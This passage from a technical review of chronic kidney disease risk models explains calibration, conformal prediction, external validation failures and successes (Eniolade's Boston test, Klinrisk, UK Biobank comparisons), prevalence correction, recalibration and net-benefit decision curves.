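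The study measured calibration by expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting patients into ten bins by predicted probability, comparing the average prediction in each bin with the share of its patients who have the disease, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on bigger bins. An error of 0.02 means predictions are off by about two percentage points on average.

Its other measure comes from conformal prediction, a way to attach a guarantee to any model's output. Instead of a probability, the method gives each patient a set of labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. It works in three steps:

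1. For each of the 60 adjustment patients, the method takes the probability that the model gave to the patient's true label and subtracts it from 1. A large result means that the model was badly wrong.
2. It sorts the 60 results and takes the 55th smallest as a cutoff. The position is 90% of 61, rounded up, and the extra 1 allows for the new patient.
3. For a new patient, it keeps every label whose result would fall at or below the cutoff.

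If the cutoff is 0.6, a label needs a probability of at least 40% to be included in a patient's set. A patient with a 95% probability of CKD gets only the label "CKD", while a patient with a 55% probability gets both labels, which means the prediction is inconclusive. If the cutoff is 0.3, a label needs at least 70%, and the second patient gets no label. Coverage is the share of patients whose set contains the true label.

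The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces more double labels. But it requires the new patients to be interchangeable with the 60, as if all had come from one source in random order. It holds on average over patients, so it may fail for a particular person or subgroup.

| Model | AUROC, Boston | Calibration error, UCI | Calibration error, Boston | Coverage, UCI | Coverage, Boston | Patients given exactly one label, Boston |
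|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 80% | 24% | 100% |
| Random forest | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 97% | 21% | 80% |
| XGBoost | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 97% | 23% | 47% |
| Support vector machine | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 92% | 22% | 94% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 98% | 25% | 99% |

The logistic regression missed its 90% target even on the UCI test records. Chance is a more likely cause than the poorly calibrated probabilities Eniolade blames, because the guarantee holds for badly calibrated models too, and there were only 60 patients to set the cutoff and 61 to check it.

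Eniolade then scored each model on a checklist of eight criteria, with thresholds fixed before the analysis. A model earned two points for meeting a threshold, one for coming within 20% of it and none otherwise, for a maximum of 16.

| Criterion | Threshold | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the outside patients | at least 0.85 | 0.48–0.58 |
| Calibration error on the outside patients | at most 0.10 | 0.68–0.76 |
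| Change in calibration error between the two groups | at most 0.05 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Coverage on the outside patients | at least 90% | 21–25% |
| Change in coverage between the two groups | at most 5 points | 57–76 points |
| Outside patients given exactly one label | at least 70% | 47–100% |
| Gap in calibration error between subgroups | under 0.05 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Code and pipeline public | yes | all five |

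Four models scored 4 and XGBoost scored 2. All five got two points for public code. The other two points went to models that gave most patients exactly one label, which is a poor criterion here. XGBoost missed those points because it gave no label to 51 of the 97 patients, a sensible result for people so unlike its training data. The logistic regression got them by giving each of the 97 patients exactly one label, even though those labels were wrong three times in four. Eniolade notes that the share of single labels means little without coverage, but the checklist still scores it separately.

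### Why the Boston test failed so badly

The logistic regression's coverage in Boston was 23 out of 97, and 23 of the 97 patients had CKD. Since every patient got exactly one label, the simplest explanation is that the model labeled everyone as having CKD and was right only about those 23. Its calibration error of 0.761 also supports this, because a model that gave every patient a 100% probability of CKD would have an error of 74 out of 97, or 0.763. Three of the other models had errors within about 0.01 of that value.

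This also changes what the AUROC means. A model that gives everyone the same probability has an AUROC of 0.5. Eniolade corrected the probabilities of four of the models with isotonic regression, which replaces a model's scores with a rising series of steps. When the 60 patients used to fit the steps are almost perfectly separated, the steps reduce to nearly a single jump from 0 to 1. If nearly all the Boston patients fell above that jump, the correction erased whatever ranking the original scores contained. An AUROC near 0.5 would then reflect saturated outputs, and the underlying models may still have some ability to tell the patients apart.

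The models should have kept much of their accuracy in the Boston test, because it was circular in their favor. Eniolade defined CKD by eGFR, which is calculated largely from creatinine, and creatinine was one of the models' inputs. Ranking the patients by creatinine alone would have given a nearly perfect AUROC.

Eniolade offers three explanations, but none seems sufficient. The first is prevalence, which was 62.5% in the UCI dataset and 23.7% in Boston. A change in prevalence alone does not affect AUROC. It does distort predicted probabilities, but if patients with CKD had looked the same in both places, and so had patients without it, the error in a well-calibrated probability could have been at most 0.40. The observed errors were 0.68 to 0.76.

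The second explanation is that some inputs were missing. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 predictors: urine concentration, urine sugar, three other urine findings, appetite and swollen feet. Eniolade filled each with a typical UCI value, the same for every patient, so those columns could not help to tell patients apart. Losing them matters, but Yang and Zhao's models did well on the UCI records without any of the kidney, urine or blood-count fields. The third explanation is that the UCI dataset is too easy and models trained on it learn boundaries that do not carry over to other patients. This is surely part of the cause, but it does not by itself explain why a model would classify everyone as ill.

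A mismatch between columns might explain the models' results at the hospital, though this is an inference from Eniolade's description of the methods. The UCI field called albumin is a urine grade from 0 to 5, and most people without the disease have a 0. Eniolade lists albumin among the results taken from the hospital's laboratory table, next to hemoglobin and sodium, and does not count urine albumin among the missing predictors. If the value was albumin in the blood, a healthy result is about 4 grams per deciliter, which the models would have treated as heavy protein leakage, making nearly every patient look ill.

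Blood pressure may have shifted the predictions in the same direction. Eniolade used systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. The UCI values lie mostly between 60 and 100, which suggests they are diastolic, the lower number, so an ordinary systolic reading of 125 would have been extreme by comparison.

Other apparent mismatches would have made patients look healthier. Eniolade put urea nitrogen where the UCI dataset has urea and describes no conversion. Without one, the value would be less than half what it should be. The diagnoses came from ICD-10, the tenth version of the international list of diagnosis codes, but American hospitals used the ninth until October 2015 and the database covers earlier years. The single code used for high blood pressure also excludes patients whose records link their high blood pressure to kidney disease. Fewer than ten of the 97 patients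 counted as having high blood pressure and fewer than ten as having diabetes, which is implausibly low for hospital patients with an average age of 62.

The code is public, so another researcher could determine which of these errors occurred. If the albumin explanation is right, the study gives little evidence of how UCI models would rank Boston patients whose data had been matched correctly. It would still illustrate a common way for models to fail, because a hospital that installs a classifier also has to match its data columns to the model's. The software would not have flagged the error, since 4 is a valid urine grade.

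The cohort's label is also based on a single hospital stay, so some of the 23 cases may have had a temporary kidney injury rather than chronic disease. With so few cases, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.5 runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. XGBoost's 0.58 could therefore easily be due to chance, though Eniolade tentatively credits it to the method's resistance to overfitting.

### A model that traveled better

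Klinrisk performed about as well in Alberta as in Manitoba, where it was developed. Ferguson and colleagues trained it on 54,037 Manitoban adults and held back another 23,159 for testing. It is a random forest adapted to outcomes that happen over time, and it uses age, sex, eGFR, ACR and 18 other routine laboratory results. They also tested it on 107,097 people in Alberta, a random third of those eligible. The two-year AUROC was 0.88 in the held-out Manitobans and 0.87 in Alberta, and the five-year AUROC was 0.84 in both. Predicted and observed risks also agreed well in both provinces.

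Two of the 18 extra tests, both liver enzymes, were not regularly available in Alberta, and the model treated them as missing. This is a much milder version of the Boston problem. Neither enzyme was among the most influential predictors, which were ACR and eGFR.

For each person, Ferguson and colleagues used the laboratory value closest to the starting date, up to a year before or after it. Values from after that date are a concern because a doctor making the forecast would not have them. When the team repeated the Alberta test using only values from the 12 months before the starting date, the AUROC did not change, which largely removes the concern.

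Navdeep Tangri's team, which had developed the model, later tested it on quite different patients. *Machine learning for prediction of chronic kidney disease progression* (2024) applied it to people with type 2 diabetes in the CANVAS and CREDENCE trials of canagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor. *Validation of the Klinrisk chronic kidney disease progression model* (2024) used FIDELITY, the combined data of two trials of finerenone, another drug that slows kidney disease. FIDELITY's 13,026 participants all had diabetes and CKD. Their average eGFR was 58, against 82 in Manitoba, and their median ACR was about 50 times as high.

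| Population | People | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Manitoba, held-out split | 23,159 | 0.88 at 2 years |
| Alberta | 107,097 | 0.87 at 2 years |
| CANVAS and CREDENCE trials | not given here | 0.81 at 1 year, 0.88 at 3 years |
| FIDELITY trials | 13,026 | 0.81 at 2 years, 0.86 at 4 years |
| US health records | 1,050,552 | 0.78 at 2 years |

Drug trials are a demanding test of whether a model works on a different mix of patients, but an easy test of whether it copes with poor data, because trial staff measure everyone on a schedule. The FIDELITY paper also contains an unexplained inconsistency. It divides participants into quarters by predicted risk, and the lowest quarter had 427 of the 1,795 outcomes while the highest had 514. If the groups are as described, and everyone without a recorded outcome is counted as free of it, the four-year AUROC could be at most about 0.65, but the paper reports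 0.86. The table is more likely to be wrong than the AUROC, because 0.86 fits the model's other results.

The US health records are closer to the conditions in which a clinic would use the model. Tangri, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Progression and Costs of Care*, applied Klinrisk to just over a million American adults whose records suggested CKD. Within two years, the disease had progressed in 1.0% of the low-risk group, 4.8% of the medium-risk group and 15.9% of the high-risk group. The model slightly overestimated risk in each tenth of the population.

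The drop in AUROC to 0.78 probably has two causes. Everyone in the study had some sign of CKD, so the range of risk was narrower than in Manitoba. The ACR values were also less accurate, because the researchers estimated any missing ones from a urine protein test or a dipstick, a paper strip that changes color. Their formula converts a dipstick reading of one plus to an ACR of 66.6, which is both the median and the upper quartile in the low-risk group. At least a quarter of that group therefore had the same value, almost certainly from a dipstick. The model still ranked patients fairly well, even though its most important predictor was only a rough estimate for many of them.

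An even larger American study covered 4.6 million adults with commercial or Medicare insurance. The Hospitalist reported that Klinrisk "correctly predicted" progression in 80–83% of people over two years and 78–83% over five, depending on the insurer. These figures are probably AUROCs of 0.80–0.83 and 0.78–0.83, not shares of people classified correctly. The full report appears to be the 2026 paper in the *Journal of the American Society of Nephrology* that Tangri, Singh and colleagues cite for a large representative US population.

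Companies with an interest in the result paid for or took part in much of this research. Bayer, which sells finerenone, funded the FIDELITY analysis, helped design and conduct it, and approved the manuscript. Bayer employees also co-wrote the study of US health records. Boehringer Ingelheim sponsored the insurance study with Carelon Research, according to Medtech Insight's *Founder Of AI Tool For Predicting Progression Of Chronic Kidney Disease*. Both drug companies stand to sell more drugs if doctors identify more people at high risk. Tangri founded the company that owns Klinrisk and took part in every test described here.

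None of this makes the results wrong, and the outcomes are based largely on laboratory values, which are hard to distort. But the model is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot download it and repeat the tests. Validation by a team with no stake in the model would strengthen the evidence more than adding another million patients would.

Tangri's recent work has moved toward what doctors do with a risk estimate. *How Lab-Based Risk Flags Help Overcome Clinical Inertia in CKD* (Halpern, 2026) describes a project Tangri presented for Kidney Week 2026, a nephrology conference, in which researchers flagged high-risk patients in the medical record and sent physicians quarterly feedback.

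### How large a loss is normal, and how many patients it takes to see it

Suleiman and colleagues give two examples of the drop in performance they expect when a sound model is moved to different patients and settings. A 2026 model by Chen and colleagues, which forecasts loss of kidney function from chest X-rays, had a C-index of 0.903 on patients from its own source and 0.851 on outside patients. The C-index is similar to the AUROC but is used for outcomes that occur at different times. A 2025 model by Li and colleagues for people with stage 4 CKD fell from an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.85. Suleiman and colleagues prefer a lower score from outside patients to a higher one from the original source.

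Klinrisk lost 0.01 in the similar province and 0.10 in the American health records. Two examples cannot establish a normal range, and researchers whose models did much worse elsewhere may not have published the results. But a loss of around 0.5, as in Boston, is so much larger that the data feed is the first thing to check.

Many studies have too few patients to detect a 0.05 drop in AUROC. Precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, usually the people with the disease or outcome. If the true AUROC is 0.85, the 95% interval is about ±0.10 with the 23 cases and 74 others in the Boston test, ±0.05 with 100 cases among 1,000 people, and ±0.02 with 400 cases among 4,000.

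Calibration needs at least as many cases. The simplest check is the ratio of observed to predicted cases. If a share *p* of people have the outcome and there are *E* cases, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from the estimate divided by *k* to the estimate times *k*, where *k* is e raised to the power 1.96 × √((1 − *p*)/*E*). With the 23 Boston cases, *k* is 1.43, so a model whose predictions were right on average could easily seem off by 30% or 40%. With 100 cases at a prevalence of 10%, *k* is 1.20.

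The usual rule of thumb for testing a model on new patients is at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it, or about 200 of each for a reliable calibration curve. Newer guidance by Riley and colleagues, which Eniolade cites, replaces this rule with a calculation based on the precision researchers need. Either way, the 48 outside patients in Ye and colleagues' study, 12 of them without advanced disease, were far too few. To get 100 cases, researchers would need to test about 1,000 people for a detection model if 10% have CKD, and follow nearly 6,000 for a two-year forecast in a population like Alberta's.

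## Calibration and the choice of a decision threshold

A model can keep its AUROC at a new hospital and still give most patients there the wrong risk, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks them. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUROC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it is 4% and would probably turn down a biopsy.

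Milder versions occur with well-known models. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test on two million British patients of two formulas that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771) but overestimated risk. With treatment starting at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and QRISK2 110. A health service that chose by AUROC would have picked NICE Framingham and treated almost twice as many men.

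Differences in prevalence and laboratory methods can distort predicted risks without much effect on how a model ranks patients. So can overfitting, which pushes predictions too close to 0 and 1. Some developers add synthetic patients to the rarer group, which also distorts risks because the disease becomes far more common in the training data than it is in reality. These distortions would have gone undetected in most CKD studies, since only 12 of the 169 that Suleiman and colleagues reviewed assessed calibration.

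### Measuring calibration

A calibration curve plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of people who have the disease on the vertical axis. If the two match at every level of risk, so that 10 in every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease, the curve follows the diagonal. Where it runs below the diagonal, the model overestimates risk. Researchers either sort people into five or ten groups by predicted risk and plot one point for each, or fit a smooth curve to everyone's data, which avoids arbitrary group boundaries.

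Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They prefer the calibration curve to any single-number summary of calibration, because you can't tell from one number at which predicted risks the errors occur. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor, and the curve was above the diagonal almost everywhere, so ADNEX underestimated the risk.

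The table below gives the usual summary numbers. In the formulas, *p* is a person's predicted risk, *y* is 1 if the person has the disease and 0 if not, and logit(*p*) is the log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). *P* is the risk that best fits the observed outcomes.

| Measure | Formula | Ideal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | sum of *y* / sum of *p* | 1 | Overestimates and underestimates that cancel out |
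| Calibration intercept | *a* in logit(*P*) = *a* + logit(*p*) | 0 | The same |
| Calibration slope | *b* in logit(*P*) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*) | 1 | Whether risks are too high or too low overall |
| Brier score | average of (*p* − *y*)² | 0 | Whether ranking or calibration is at fault |
| Expected calibration error | gap between average *p* and average *y* in each group, averaged with more weight on larger groups | 0 | The direction of the error, and opposite errors within a group |

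For ADNEX, the observed-to-expected ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. The intercept was 0.81, which means the women's odds of cancer were about 2.2 (e^0.81) times what the model predicted. The slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1. A slope well below 1 is the usual sign of overfitting and means that predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk people and too low for low-risk people. A slope above 1 means that predictions are not extreme enough.

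The name "calibration slope" is misleading. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, reviewed 40 papers that reported a calibration slope and found that 30 interpreted it as a measure of calibration. But a model whose odds are 15 times too high for every patient still has the ideal slope of 1. The calibration intercept would reveal that error, so the two should be reported together. Van Calster, McLernon and their co-authors warn that the calibration curve can deviate from the diagonal even when both values are close to ideal.

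A good calibration score does not make a model useful, either. Suppose a clinic where 10% of patients have CKD gives every patient a predicted risk of 10%. The observed-to-expected ratio is 1, the intercept is 0 and the expected calibration error is 0, although the prediction cannot distinguish anyone from anyone else. (Expected calibration error is the measure that reached 0.68 to 0.76 in Eniolade's Boston test.)

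The Brier score, for which 0 is perfect, would be 0.09 in that clinic. A low score means little by itself when a disease is rare, because predicting the prevalence for everyone also gives a low score. That baseline equals the prevalence times one minus the prevalence, so it is 0.25 when half the people are ill and 0.03 when 3% are. The scaled Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to this baseline, so a model that only matches the baseline scores 0.

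### Correcting for a different prevalence

Suppose that a model trained on the UCI dataset, where 62.5% of the patients have the CKD label, gives someone at a clinic a 70% risk. If only 10% of the clinic's patients have CKD, that figure is much too high. Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction:

1. Convert the prediction to odds: 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33.
2. Divide by the odds of disease in the training data, 0.625 / 0.375 = 1.67. The result, 1.4, is the strength of the evidence in the person's own data.
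3. Multiply by the odds of disease at the clinic, 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111. The result is 0.156.
4. Convert back to a probability: 0.156 / 1.156 = 0.135, or about 13%.

The original 70% sounded alarming, but it was barely above the 62.5% that the model would have given to a UCI patient about whom it knew nothing. Steps 2 and 3 together divide the odds by 15 for every patient, with these results:

| Predicted risk, trained at 62.5% prevalence | Corrected risk at 10% prevalence |
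|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 99% | 87% |

A doctor who tested everyone with an uncorrected risk above 10% would be testing people whose actual risk was as low as 0.7%. On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts ln 15, or 2.71, from every prediction, which is the same as changing the calibration intercept. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the rule this way and adds that the correction doesn't change the size of an error in the model's log-odds, although the error in the probability may grow or shrink.

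The correction assumes that the disease is rarer in the clinic than in the training data, but that people with and without it look the same in both. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) calls this prior probability shift, and notes that it most often arises when researchers over-represent a rare group in the training data, for example by recruiting cases and controls separately. The UCI dataset over-represents cases in this way, but its cases also seem to be much sicker than those a clinic would find by screening, which would break the assumption.

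For a flag with 90% sensitivity and specificity on the UCI records, the correction puts a flagged clinic patient's risk of CKD at 50%, as worked out earlier. If the flag catches only 60% of the clinic's milder cases and wrongly flags 25% of the patients without CKD, who are older and sicker than the UCI comparison group, the true risk is 21%.

Correcting for prevalence can even shift predictions in the wrong direction. Van Calster, McLernon and their co-authors describe a model for blocked coronary arteries in people with chest pain, trained on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck the share was 44%, so the correction would have raised everyone's odds by 75%. But the model was already overestimating their risk. Its calibration intercept was −1.04, which means the odds needed to be cut by about 65%.

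### Recalibrating on local patients

A clinic with test results for some of its own patients can estimate the correction instead of assuming it. The standard method is logistic recalibration, which uses the equation for the calibration slope:

logit(new risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(old risk)

The clinic finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit its own patients' outcomes. If it keeps *b* at 1 and estimates only *a*, everyone's odds are multiplied by the same factor, as in the correction for prevalence. If it also estimates *b*, a value below 1 brings extreme predictions closer together. For example, if *a* is −1 and *b* is 0.6, a predicted 90% becomes 58% and a predicted 10% becomes 9%. Isotonic regression, the stepwise method that Eniolade used, can follow any rising curve, but it is more likely to fit noise in a small sample.

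Logistic recalibration does not change how a model ranks patients, so it cannot fix poor ranking. When Van Calster, Collins and their co-authors recalibrated ADNEX, its expected calibration error fell from 0.091 to 0.017 and its Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, while the AUROC stayed at 0.911. The intercept and slope were exactly 0 and 1 after recalibration, but this was inevitable because the team fitted and tested the correction on the same 894 women. Testing it on new patients would give a fairer estimate of calibration.

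The local sample can be much smaller than the one needed to train a model, but it needs more than a handful of cases. At a prevalence of 10%, a sample of 100 people contains about ten cases, and the 95% interval for *a* is at best about ±0.65. The corrected 13% from the earlier example could come out anywhere between 7% and 23%. With 500 people, the range narrows to 10–17%. Estimating *b* as well adds uncertainty, and re-estimating the whole model needs even more data.

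*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a preregistered simulation, compares these choices using local samples of 100 or 500 patients. It applies no recalibration, recalibration of the intercept only, recalibration of the intercept and slope, or isotonic regression. A sample in which everyone has the same outcome counts as a failure. At a prevalence of 3%, about one in twenty samples of 100 patients contains no cases. The simulation also evaluates a rule under which a hospital tests the original predictions, recalibrates the intercept and slope on 500 patients if the test finds a problem, and flags the model as unsuitable if a second test still finds one.

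The main difficulty in checking calibration for CKD is establishing who has the disease. Two hundred cases are enough for a reliable calibration curve, but at a prevalence of 10%, finding them means giving blood and urine tests to about 2,000 people and repeating abnormal tests at least three months later. Many clinics would have to screen a large share of their patients to do this.

### Sixteen kidney models in half a million British adults

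Zhang et al. (2026), in *Comparative performance of risk prediction models for kidney disease*, tested the calibration of 16 published risk models on 497,896 adults in UK Biobank, a research cohort that recruited people aged 38 to 73 across the UK between 2006 and 2010. Seven of the models were for the general population and nine for people with type 2 diabetes. All date from 2008 to 2019 and predict CKD or kidney failure over 4 to 10 years. They are simpler than most classifiers in the recent literature because Zhang et al. needed models with public equations and with predictors that UK Biobank had collected.

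Nobody in the analysis had recorded kidney disease at the start. Over a median follow-up of 12.2 years, 15,670 of the 474,598 people without diabetes (3.3%) were diagnosed with CKD, as were 3,598 of the 23,298 people with type 2 diabetes (15.4%).

Among people without diabetes, the seven general models ranked people fairly well, with c-indices from 0.695 to 0.806, but the risks they predicted were mostly far too high, with slopes from 0.13 to 0.69. These slopes appear to come from straight lines through the calibration plots, on the ordinary probability scale, so they can't be read like the log-odds slope defined above. With an intercept near zero, a slope of 0.13 means about 13 recorded cases for every 100 predicted. The best model, which O'Seaghdha and colleagues developed in the United States, had a slope of 0.69 and an intercept of −0.011, so a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to about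 6%.

| Prediction method, people without diabetes | C-index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| O'Seaghdha | 0.806 | 0.03 |
| Nelson | 0.803 | 0.17 |
| Umesawa | 0.800 | 0.11 |
| The same 3.3% risk for everyone | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Zhang et al. interpret the O'Seaghdha model's Brier score as showing that it was the most accurate of the seven models. The last row, which is not in their paper, shows that predicting the average risk for everyone would score about the same. The three models rank people almost equally well, but with so few cases, the Nelson model could have a Brier score of 0.17 only if its predictions were typically around 40%, when the actual five-year risk was under 3.3%. An error that large could come from a mistake in converting one of the inputs, as may have happened in the Boston test, or from a real difference between the populations.

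In people with type 2 diabetes, the c-indices for CKD were lower, from 0.603 to 0.758. The O'Seaghdha model was again the best calibrated, with a slope of 0.94, and most of the others overpredicted, with slopes from 0.22 to 0.58. For kidney failure, the c-indices reached 0.88, but most models underpredicted heavily, with slopes from 3.08 to 5.29.

Zhang et al. then re-estimated only the intercepts, which improved calibration considerably for most models. They conclude that differences in baseline rates caused most of the miscalibration and call for recalibration before any clinical use.

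### Did the models overpredict, or did the records undercount?

Zhang et al. took their outcomes from diagnosis codes in hospital records, but many people with CKD never receive a code. They cite an Australian study in which the codes missed 45.9% of CKD cases among general medical patients. At that rate, the records would show only about 5 of every 10 cases, so a model that correctly predicted 10 would seem to have predicted almost twice as many as there were.

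If the UK Biobank codes missed the same share, the true number of cases would be about 1.85 times the recorded number, and every slope would rise by that factor. The O'Seaghdha model's slope would rise from 0.69 to about 1.3, which would mean the model was underpredicting. The lowest slope would rise only from 0.13 to 0.24. The undercount was probably worse in UK Biobank than in Australia, because the Australian patients were all in hospital, whereas a Biobank participant with mild CKD and no hospital admission could not receive a code. But missed codes alone would explain a slope of 0.13 only if the hospital records had caught about one case in eight.

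The results for kidney failure give the objection some support. Zhang et al. note that earlier research found that codes identify kidney failure accurately, and most of the models underpredicted it. But their list of codes for kidney failure includes N19 (unspecified kidney failure), which may have included people with milder disease.

Two facts suggest that coding is not the whole explanation. All seven general models were tested on the same records, so an undercount cannot easily explain the fivefold difference in their slopes, even allowing for their different time spans. Miscalibration also appeared in general-practice records, which do not depend on a hospital admission. *An external validation of models to predict the onset of chronic kidney disease* (2016) tested seven models on such records from Salford, England. All seven separated future cases from other people well, but only two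 were well calibrated.

Most of the models probably do overpredict, but by less than the published slopes suggest, and the O'Seaghdha model may not overpredict at all. The coding problem also affects recalibration. If a hospital recalibrated a model to its own diagnosis codes, it would lower the predicted risks to match the rate at which its doctors record CKD, which would hide the undiagnosed patients whom screening is meant to find. Recalibration therefore has to use local outcomes from blood and urine tests.

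### A model that underpredicted

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model*, predicted whether a patient's CKD stage would worsen within three years after surgeons removed a cancerous kidney. They trained five algorithms on 229 patients at a hospital in Qingdao, China, then tested them on another 100 patients there and on 320 at seven other hospitals. Their preferred model used LightGBM, a method that adds up the outputs of decision trees. Its AUROC was 0.75 in both tests.

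The stage worsened in 45.6% of the patients at the other hospitals, compared with 23.7% in Qingdao, and the model underestimated their risk. The calibration intercept was 0.61, which on its own would raise a predicted 20% to a little over 31%. The calibration slope was 0.56, so the predictions were also too extreme. The Brier score was 0.156 in Qingdao and 0.255 elsewhere. Assigning all 320 outside patients a 45.6% risk would have given a Brier score of 0.248, slightly better than the model's, even though the model ranked patients as well as it had in Qingdao.

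Correcting for prevalence would have raised the odds too much, since the change in incidence implies multiplying them by 2.7, while the intercept corresponds to a factor of 1.8. One reason may be that the outcome counted any move to a worse stage. The outside patients had better kidney function before surgery, with a median eGFR of 98 against 84. A fall to 65 moves a patient who started at 98 from stage G1 to G2 but leaves one who started at 84 in G2. The higher incidence could therefore partly reflect where patients started relative to the stage boundaries. Wang and colleagues also measured the outcome only once, so some of the changes may have been temporary.

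The training method used synthetic patients to balance the groups, which normally inflates predicted risks. This probably hid part of the underprediction at the other hospitals.

Recalibration could correct the intercept and slope of the LightGBM model. It would not help the team's logistic regression, whose calibration slope outside Qingdao was 0.01, because recalibrating that model would give every patient nearly the same risk.

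### What a threshold means

A predicted risk changes care only if a doctor acts when it exceeds some level. That level, the decision threshold, depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. A doctor who would test up to ten people to find one case accepts up to nine false alarms per case, which corresponds to a threshold of 10%. A threshold of 1% corresponds to accepting up to 99 false alarms per case.

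The right threshold for CKD depends on what a positive result leads to. Blood and urine tests are cheap and safe, so a low threshold makes sense when the model only decides whom to test. Referral to a specialist uses a scarcer resource. The KFRE referral threshold, a 3–5% risk over five years, is for kidney failure, a much worse outcome than CKD. For a drug, the threshold depends on the benefit and the side effects. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people. Its benefit equals its harm at a heart attack risk of 10%, or 5% if the drug cuts the risk by a fifth.

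Many researchers choose the threshold from the data. Wang and colleagues, for example, used the one that maximized the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Van Calster, Collins and their co-authors object that this treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine, and that it implies a threshold equal to the prevalence. A clinic where the disease is more common would then test people only at a higher predicted risk, even though a needless test or a missed case does the same harm there as anywhere else.

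### Net benefit

Net benefit puts cases found and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = true positives / *N* − (false positives / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the threshold. The last factor is the weight of one false alarm relative to one case found, which is 1/9 at a threshold of 10% and 1/99 at 1%.

Suppose 10,000 people include 1,000 with CKD, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 900 people correctly and 900 wrongly. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.09 − 0.09 / 9 = 0.08. Testing everyone finds all 1,000 cases but also tests 9,000 people without the disease, so its net benefit is 0.10 − 0.90 / 9 = 0. Testing nobody always has a net benefit of 0. The classifier's net benefit equals that of finding 800 cases with no false alarms.

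| Threshold | Classifier | Test everyone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.089 | 0.091 | Test everyone |
| 5% | 0.085 | 0.053 | Classifier |
| 10% | 0.080 | 0 | Classifier |
| 20% | 0.068 | −0.125 | Classifier |
| 50% | 0 | −0.80 | Classifier and testing nobody tie |

At a threshold of 1%, the 100 cases that the classifier misses outweigh the 8,100 unnecessary tests that it avoids. Testing everyone and testing only flagged people are equally good at a threshold of 1.2%, which is the share of unflagged people who have CKD (100 of 8,200). Testing only flagged people remains better than testing no one up to a threshold of 50%, the positive predictive value. Doctors should test only flagged people when the threshold is between 1.2% and 50%. Below that range they should test everyone, and above it no one.

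The table assumes that the same people are flagged at every threshold. A model that gives probabilities would flag more people as the threshold fell, so its net benefit would usually be at least as good as that of testing everyone, provided the probabilities are right. Researchers plot net benefit over a range of thresholds as a decision curve. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the model. Vickers and colleagues suggest either subtracting this cost or weighing it informally against the gain.

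### Why accuracy misleads at a low threshold

Net benefit penalizes wrong risks, while accuracy can reward them. Van Calster, Collins and their co-authors simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people in which they knew everyone's true risk, with an average of 30%. They then distorted the risks in ways that did not change the ranking. One distortion made them too extreme and too low. At a threshold of 10%, the results were:

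| Risks given to patients | AUROC | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.746 | 41% | 0.231 |
| Distorted risks | 0.746 | 71% | 0.161 |

Treating everyone would have had a net benefit of about 0.227, so the distorted model was worse than no model. Its accuracy was higher only because it flagged fewer people, and most people did not have the disease. A developer who compared the two models by accuracy would have chosen the harmful one.

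ADNEX showed the same effect on real patients. After recalibration, its accuracy at the 10% threshold dropped from 79% to 69%, because it flagged about 105 more women with benign tumors and detected about 13 more cancers. At this threshold, nine false alarms offset one detected cancer, so the net benefit barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.444.

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of this work, recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for people with and without the outcome.

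### Decision curves for the kidney models

Zhang et al. calculated decision curves for all their models. Among people without diabetes, most of the seven general models had a modest advantage over both testing everyone and testing nobody at thresholds below 3%. The O'Seaghdha model still had a positive net benefit at 8%. Zhang et al. consider thresholds from 5% to 30% clinically relevant, but across most of that range the models did about as well as testing nobody, or worse.

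The low rate of disease partly explains this. Net benefit cannot exceed the share of people with the outcome, here 3.3%, and few people in such a group have a true risk above 10%. Overprediction lowers net benefit further by pushing low-risk people over the threshold.

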